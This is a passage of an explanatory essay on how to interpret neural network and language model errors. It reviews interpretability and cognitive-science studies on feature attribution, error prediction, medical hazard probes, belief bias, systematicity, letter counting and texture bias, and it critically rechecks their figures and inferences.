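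New questions, such as whether 9.85 is greater than 9.9, could help separate these explanations. September has 30 days, and no ninth chapter in the Bible has 85 verses, so a model that treats the numbers as dates or verses should be less likely to rank 9.85 higher. A model that compares 85 with 9, as people do with software versions, should still make the mistake.

A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* described correcting another error in the same way. Llama had said that "berry" contains no r's. The reader found active neurons associated with currency and Indian cities, connected them with "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then correctly answered that there are two. The reader didn't mention suppressing any other neurons, so we can't tell whether that would also have corrected the answer.

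### A feature for cryptographic keys

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested a similar explanation with several controls, and it failed. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model was right 79.7% of the time. They compared 24,576 features between the successes and the failures. The feature that differed most, labeled "cryptographic keys", was on average 56 times as active in the failures.

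GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about giving someone "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation was that "keys" had activated the idea of encryption, which then interfered with choosing the right name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first removed the feature from the activations. If it had caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 sentences should have risen, but it fell from three correct answers to two. Next they tried to predict failures from the activations, scoring the predictions by AUC (here, the probability that a failure scores higher than a success). The feature alone reached 0.839, the hundred best features 0.927, and the raw activations 0.929, so splitting the activations into labelled features did not improve prediction. Finally, they generated the sentences again with different random choices. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the "keys"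 sentences in each of five sets, including the original, but this feature ranked first in only one.

The error pattern is therefore real, but the explanation for it is probably wrong. Removing one feature at one layer doesn't rule out a cause that involves several features or an earlier layer. A much simpler possibility is that GPT-2 continued with "the", because people often write "the keys to the house" or "the keys to the car". This would be scored as a failure, since only the right name counts as correct. Reading the 42 wrong answers would quickly show whether this happened.

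### Predicting which answers will be wrong

An explanation that passes an intervention test should also help predict errors on inputs that weren't used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They used five tasks and changed the prompts in ten ways that should not affect the right answer, such as rewording them or translating names.

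Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that earlier work has identified. In the task with John and Mary, the model has to determine whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. They use swapping to find the part of the activations that encodes this position. For a new sentence, they copy that part into the model's processing of several other sentences that it answers correctly. If the right name in the new sentence came second, the model should now give the second name in each of the other sentences. If it does so consistently, they predict that its answer to the new sentence is right.

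They compared this with two simpler methods. One measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives each method's AUC, using the best reported variant for confidence and for simulation.

| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
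|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | None | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Choosing the right name | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | None | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | Longer text | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

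Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. The probe on the last token was much less reliable. When Huang and colleagues reworded the sentences about names, its AUC fell to 0.444, worse than guessing. It had probably learned something that correlated with right answers only in the original wording. Knowing which information the model uses helps avoid this problem.

The advantage is smaller where the mechanism is poorly understood. Multiple-choice questions on many subjects share little except their format, and on these the model's confidence alone predicted errors slightly better when the prompts were unchanged. The method also predicts only whether an answer is wrong. A harder test of an explanation would be to predict which wrong answer the model gives, as researchers did with pupils' subtraction bugs.

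### Reading an error without being able to correct it

The least encouraging results come from a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Two models were given 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention or faced some other hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144, or 45.1%, yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-percentage-point difference as the gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

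The two figures measure different things, however. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model reported. For a system that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it detects and the share of harmless cases it passes. Qwen passed 84.4% of the harmless cases, so its figure is

(45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 ≈ 64.8%

and the gap in AUROC is about 33 points.

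Part of the probe's success may also come from how the cases were written. Physicians made up 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that recognised only which collection a case came from, and rated every made-up case as hazardous, would reach an AUROC of

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 83%

The grading was also flawed, because the program looked for keywords in the model's answers and missed advice in unexpected wording, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With an improved program, the detection rate was 72.9%, or 105 of the 144 hazards. About half of the 79 misses originally recorded were therefore probably grading errors.

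Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that processes text through a layer of named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen. The table gives the counts under the original grading.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
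| Setting 20 features to their levels in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Pushing layer 22 towards detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Pushing layer 23 towards detected hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

In Steerling-8B, the random change worked as well as the targeted one, so those corrections are not evidence that the concepts mattered. Intervening on the features changed none of Qwen's classifications. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but a faulty procedure could produce the same result. Testing an intervention already known to change the output would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

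The last intervention did best. At half its strength, a random push corrected three errors and lost nine correct detections, while the targeted push had a net gain of ten. The direction therefore probably had some effect. But Basu and colleagues calculated it by comparing detected hazards with missed ones, and roughly half of the missed ones may have been correct answers in different words. The direction could partly be one for phrasing advice in a way the program recognised.

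Even without these problems, a failed correction would be only weak evidence against an explanation. Rai and colleagues strengthened heads that act directly on a model's choice among four tokens. But an answer about a patient can run to 300 tokens, and a single intervention may be too crude to control it, even if the probe has found information that the model uses. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag cases for human review instead, which requires no correction inside the model. The probe would first need testing on hazardous and harmless cases from the same source, so that it couldn't distinguish them by writing style.

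## Ways in which error patterns mislead

An explanation can account for every error in a set and still be wrong, because another explanation may account for them equally well. Four inferences are easy to make too soon: that two kinds of error come from two faulty parts of the model, that a model that makes the same errors as people reasons like them, that a model that fails a task lacks the ability to do it, and that the first plausible cause is the real one. Each is sometimes correct, but all four go wrong because nobody works out what errors a rival explanation would produce and then looks for them.

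### Two kinds of error from one fault

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may make both errors of meaning, such as reading "peach" as "apricot", and visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". A natural explanation is that they have two injuries, one affecting word meanings and the other letter recognition.

Neuropsychologists had a good reason to attribute different kinds of reading error to separate injuries. If one patient makes only errors of meaning and another makes only visual errors, it is hard to see how damage to a single part could explain both. But nearly all patients who make errors of meaning in reading also make visual errors. If the injuries were separate, patients should sometimes have one without the other.

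In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed that damage to one part of a neural network can cause several kinds of error. They trained a small network to convert the letters of 40 short words into features of their meanings, then damaged it in one place at a time by removing units or connections or by adding noise. Damage almost anywhere produced some wrong words that resembled the right one in spelling, some that resembled it in meaning, and some that resembled it in both.

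The network settled into the nearest meaning it had learned. Words with similar spellings started close together, and words with similar meanings ended close together, so a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could turn "cat" into "cot" or "dog".

To test whether two kinds of error have different causes, researchers can damage one part of a working system and see whether one kind appears without the other. The same test applies to the misaligned numbers and wrong carries that Bie and colleagues found in addition problems. Those errors have different descriptions, but only an intervention that removed one kind and left the other would show that they have different causes.

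In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged network with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. They had records of 88 patients naming 175 pictures. They gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, while adding random noise to the parameters in one of its 40 layers. They varied the layer, the amount of damage and the random numbers, which produced about 37 million attempts.

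LLaVA has to choose among words with related meanings, but it has no stage that assembles a word's sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that it would share the patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound. For each kind of response, they ranked the pictures by how often each one elicited it, once for the patients and once for the model, and then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

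| Response to a picture of a cat | Should the rankings match? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | Yes | 0.44 |
| No response | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Word related in both meaning and sound, such as "rat" | Yes | 0.41 |
| Non-word that resembles "cat" | Unclear | 0.35 |
| Word related in meaning, such as "dog" | Yes | 0.32 |
| Word related in sound, such as "mat" | No | 0.11 |
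| Invented word unlike "cat" | No | 0.08 |

All six clear predictions were correct, and Yang and colleagues conclude that people produce words in at least two separable stages. Their argument depends on which pictures caused which errors. The variety of errors doesn't support the conclusion, since one kind of damage to one layer at a time produced all eight kinds of response, much as in Hinton and Shallice's network.

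That evidence is only suggestive. Some pictures, such as the stethoscope, are hard for both the patients and the model, and a hard picture will produce more errors of most kinds. Yang and colleagues explain the match for non-words this way. The difference between the correlations for words related in meaning and words related in sound is also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.17 to 0.46 for meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for sound). When only layer 19 was damaged, the correlation for words related in sound rose to 0.27, although that was the highest value among the 40 layers.

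The clearest mismatch is that, leaving aside cases of no response, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's. Yet the similarity between their response profiles averaged 0.88 out of 1. Shared correct answers can keep this figure high even when the errors differ. Suppose patients name a picture correctly 70% of the time, distort the word 20% of the time and choose a related word 10% of the time. If the model has the same percentages but gives no response where the patients distort the word, the similarity is still 0.93. Comparing only the wrong answers would be a better test of whether the model and the patients fail in the same way.

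### Errors that people make too

Many people accept the argument that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors, an effect psychologists call belief bias.

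*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports the same bias in several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even after allowing for whether the conclusion was believable.

Language models and people both tend to accept bad arguments when the conclusion is believable. This shared bias has two possible origins. Models may have copied bad inferences that people wrote down. Or people and models may both have learned that believability is a useful shortcut, because most of the conclusions they encounter are true. Only in the second case would models and people have the bias for a similar reason.

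The best evidence for a shared process comes from Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026). They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday situations. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. The painting is still north of him, but people got such problems right only 58% of the time, compared with 64% when the object was a distant place such as Chicago. The categories that were hard for people were also hard for Google's Gemma 4 12B (a correlation of 0.89). People who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so carelessness can't explain most of their errors.

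Studdiford and Lupyan identified the attention heads in Gemma that responded most to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Compared with disabling random heads, disabling these heads reduced the model's resemblance to people more, and disabling the heads most sensitive to the relation, such as north or south, reduced it less. The researchers conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching.

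The random heads are a good control, but the experiment intervenes only on the models. People's answers vary with the content, so removing the heads that carry content should weaken the models' correlation with people, whatever makes people's answers vary. The most accurate models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while people scored 71%.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors. In one problem, the stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The answer key says the stew gets colder, because it isn't on the stove. Fewer than 1% of participants chose this answer, although 79% did when the problem used coffee instead of stew. People usually assume that a story mentions a stove for a reason, and heating stew is an obvious one. A model trained on human writing could easily make the same assumption. As with Bradley's multiple-choice questions,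 a nearly unanimous mistake is a reason to check the key. Adding that the stew stays on the table all evening would show whether people had misread the situation or reasoned badly about it.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of belief bias in models' activations. They measured the bias by comparing accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, the figures were

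valid arguments: 100.0% (plausible conclusion) − 60.9% (implausible) = 39.1 points
invalid arguments: 98.0% (implausible conclusion) − 67.5% (plausible) = 30.5 points
content effect: (39.1 + 30.5) / 2 = 34.8 points

In one study, the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that distinguishes "true" from "false". The directions for two unrelated distinctions were much less similar to the validity direction. Pushing the activations towards "true" could also make the model call an invalid argument valid. This is good evidence that the model partly confuses validity with truth.

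A correction designed to separate the two directions cut the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, on a different mixture of arguments. Written reasoning also reduced the effect, to 9.6 points, but across the models tested it didn't reliably make the two directions less similar, so their overlap can't fully explain the effect. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), another study found that models learn reasoning steps that don't depend on content, but that these steps are entangled with knowledge about the world.

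Bertolazzi and colleagues favour a theory in which people have a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one, and belief bias comes from the fast one. If that is right, the same bias has different causes in people and models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that people may not need two systems, since a single network can be both biased and careful. Evidence about the average size of the bias can't settle which view is right.

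Similar biases can produce different mistakes. In a classic 1983 experiment described by Lampinen and colleagues, people accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but were less consistent in rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Qwen3-14B more often made the second mistake, accepting only 9% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions but rejecting 39% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. The comparison is rough because the people and the model were given different arguments.

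Another example is the Wason task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over D and 7. People often choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule. Lampinen and colleagues found that models made this mistake less often than people, but more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. This difference depended partly on how they scored the models' answers.

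Newer work also finds that models' errors partly resemble people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a search for short programs that reproduce each wrong answer, similar to what Brown and Burton did for subtraction. People and reasoning models made broadly similar types of error, but the programs needed an extra arithmetic step for about 5% of the human errors and 10–16% of the models'. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models for several well-known human biases. The models tended to err in the opposite direction from people, except in anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

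Belief bias has also become small in some models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a gap of 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models may not reason differently, though. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) notes that recent commercial models no longer make the classic errors on psychologists' tests, but suggests that they may recognise the problems. New problems with the same structure would help to distinguish recognition from a change in reasoning.

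### When failure doesn't mean inability

Repeated failure on a fair test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model with the ability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 5% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability (0.95/0.10). If there is also a 50% chance that the test's format would make any model fail, the ratio drops to about 1.8 (0.975/0.55), and a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

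Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired person may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model taking a false-belief test, which measures whether the model can tell that someone is mistaken. The model may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

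The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a fair comparison has to put people and machines under similar constraints. An image classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may give an absurd-looking answer, such as "armadillo" for a meaningless pattern, but people who have to choose from such a list often pick the same label. Comparisons with language models can also be unfair, for instance when people receive instructions and practice and the model gets only the question. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for dismissing an ability because a model doesn't exercise it as people do, or for holding models to a standard that people would also fail.

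A low score can also hide partial success. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that had to add an ending, "qw", to certain words according to an invented rule. In one run, a model wrote "admired-sqw" and "ruled-gqw", putting an extra letter before the ending each time. These answers are wrong, but they have a consistent form. In other runs the model made different mistakes, as VanLehn's pupils did, so a count of correct answers would miss the pattern. (The judgement that the attempts were systematic was partly subjective.)

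The distinction between competence and performance lets someone who believes a model has an ability blame every failure on the prompt, the format or the length of the answer. People's errors can be excused in the same way, which is why Studdiford and Lupyan asked their participants the same questions twice. Such an explanation is only useful if it identifies a specific obstacle and predicts that the errors will disappear when the obstacle is removed. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly once commas separated them, which supports blaming the format for its earlier error. In the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, the model still failed when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the output couldn't fully explain the failure.

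A dispute about a much smaller network shows how to challenge a competence defence. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that stores the names and the relation as separate symbols will normally have this property, which they called systematicity, but nothing guarantees that a neural network will. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a network on many small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times.

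In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the network on 100 new phrases, varying which words stood for which colours. It got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 25 wrong under every assignment, and the rest right only under some. One of the phrases corresponds to "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should produce three blue discs followed by red, blue and red. Accuracy on this phrase was 62% when green was the colour being tested in a new combination and 16% when yellow was. A system that applied the rule regardless of colour would be equally accurate in both cases.

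Lake suggested that the order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised accuracy on this phrase from 46% to 64%, so order was part of the problem, but most of the failures remained. If one accepts a second reading of the phrase, accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Goodale and Mascarenhas count the effect of order as another failure of systematicity, while a defender could call it an obstacle to performance.

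Their better argument is that the network's errors in repetition follow its training examples, in a way the usual excuses don't predict. The network had trained on operations that produced between two and eight discs. It could learn to repeat something two to eight times, though less reliably towards eight, but it couldn't learn to repeat it nine times or just once. Limited memory might explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one. When they trained a network without any operations that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, either. An earlier critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), also found that Lake and Baroni's network often failed to combine what it had learned.

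This is good evidence that the network doesn't follow general rules. It is much weaker evidence for Goodale and Mascarenhas's broader conclusion that current neural networks without specially built-in constraints don't behave systematically, because their experiments covered one small design. They also didn't test people on the new phrases, though they strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares people and models on another task. People who had met a new verb in active sentences could use it in passive ones, while models did consistently worse with the passive.

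Errors can count against a claim that a network follows rules, but the absence of errors can't establish it, because a system with no rules could avoid errors by memorising every sentence of a very small language. Even perfect answers wouldn't have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to explain why minds are systematic.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's. Boman pointed out that a model could count them by adding up the r's in each token, which is an objection to the popular explanation that the tokenizer hides the letters. That explanation is attractive because it would account for similar errors in many models.

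The study by Fu and colleagues that Boman cites makes the simple explanation less likely. They found that models could generally recognise which letters were in a word but had trouble counting them, especially letters that occurred more than twice. Errors were more frequent for common letters, possibly because these are repeated more often. The link they found between errors and the number of tokens is hard to interpret because words with more tokens usually have more letters.

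Two explanations both predict mistakes on "strawberry" but make different predictions in other cases. In the following tests, the model must answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

| Test | If the model doesn't know the letters | If the model can't count reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a word contains an r | Many errors | Few errors |
| Put a space between the letters and ask for the number of r's | Most errors disappear | Errors remain when there are several r's |
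| Repeat a word that is a single token and ask how many times it occurs | No special difficulty | Errors as the list gets longer |

Fu and colleagues' result on recognising letters supports the explanation in the right-hand column of the first row, and the miscounted apples support the one in the third. McCoy and colleagues' letter-counting test suggests another cause. GPT-4 was far more accurate when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and tokens hiding their letters from the model are unlikely to explain such a large difference between neighbouring numbers. The tokenizer may still contribute to these errors, because a model could have learned the letters in common tokens but not in rare ones, and also count badly.

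Boman suggests using invented strings as well as real words to separate the causes further. Spaces between letters help, but they change the text as well as the tokens, so an improvement isn't due to the tokenizer alone.

Reasoning models now usually count letters in ordinary words correctly by spelling the words out and keeping a running count. Being able to spell a word shows that they can recover its letters from its tokens. But spelling both separates the letters and divides the counting into steps, so the improvement doesn't show whether the earlier errors came from difficulty seeing the letters or from counting without intermediate steps. Boman proposes comparing the effect of correct working with that of irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text helped as much, the benefit would come from extra computation and not from seeing the letters. "Strawberry" is no longer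 a good test, because so many web pages give the answer.

The people who blamed the Pravda network's articles in training data made a similar leap, without a test that switched search off.

### Do image classifiers prefer texture?

Testing one rival explanation may not be enough. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The researchers concluded that such classifiers are biased towards texture.

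Pictures whose shape and texture conflict were a much better test than a list of ordinary mistakes, because relying on shape and relying on texture predicted different answers to the same picture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the network on pictures with misleading textures, it chose shape far more often. This showed that training can change which cue a network follows when the two conflict.

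However, the measure leaves out answers that match neither cue. In an invented example, a classifier names the shape in 10 of 100 such pictures, the texture in 30 and something else in 60. Its measured texture preference is 30 out of 40, or 75%, although it followed the texture in only 30% of the pictures. The process that makes the pictures may also spoil small details of shape, such as the edge of an ear, while keeping the overall outline and adding texture everywhere. A classifier that depended on those details would seem to prefer texture.

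Tom Burgert and colleagues tested that possibility in 2025. They suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn, instead of making the cues compete, and measured how much recognition declined in people and in networks. They found that the standard classifiers relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and were not inherently biased towards texture. Newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance on local shape.

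Their method is also difficult because it requires judging when two kinds of damage are equally severe. Comparing slight blurring with cutting a picture into many pieces would make shape seem more important than texture, while comparing heavy blurring with cutting it into a few pieces would make texture seem more important. Testing people on the same pictures helps, but the same change may disrupt people and networks to different degrees. Texture is also hard to separate from local shape, since fur consists of many short edges. Both experiments are consistent with a classifier that uses small details more than the whole outline, and the original errors may not be able to show more than that.

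Burgert and colleagues also found that the preferred cue depended on the type of image. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A preference measured on everyday photographs may therefore reflect which cues were useful in those photographs rather than a general property of the networks.
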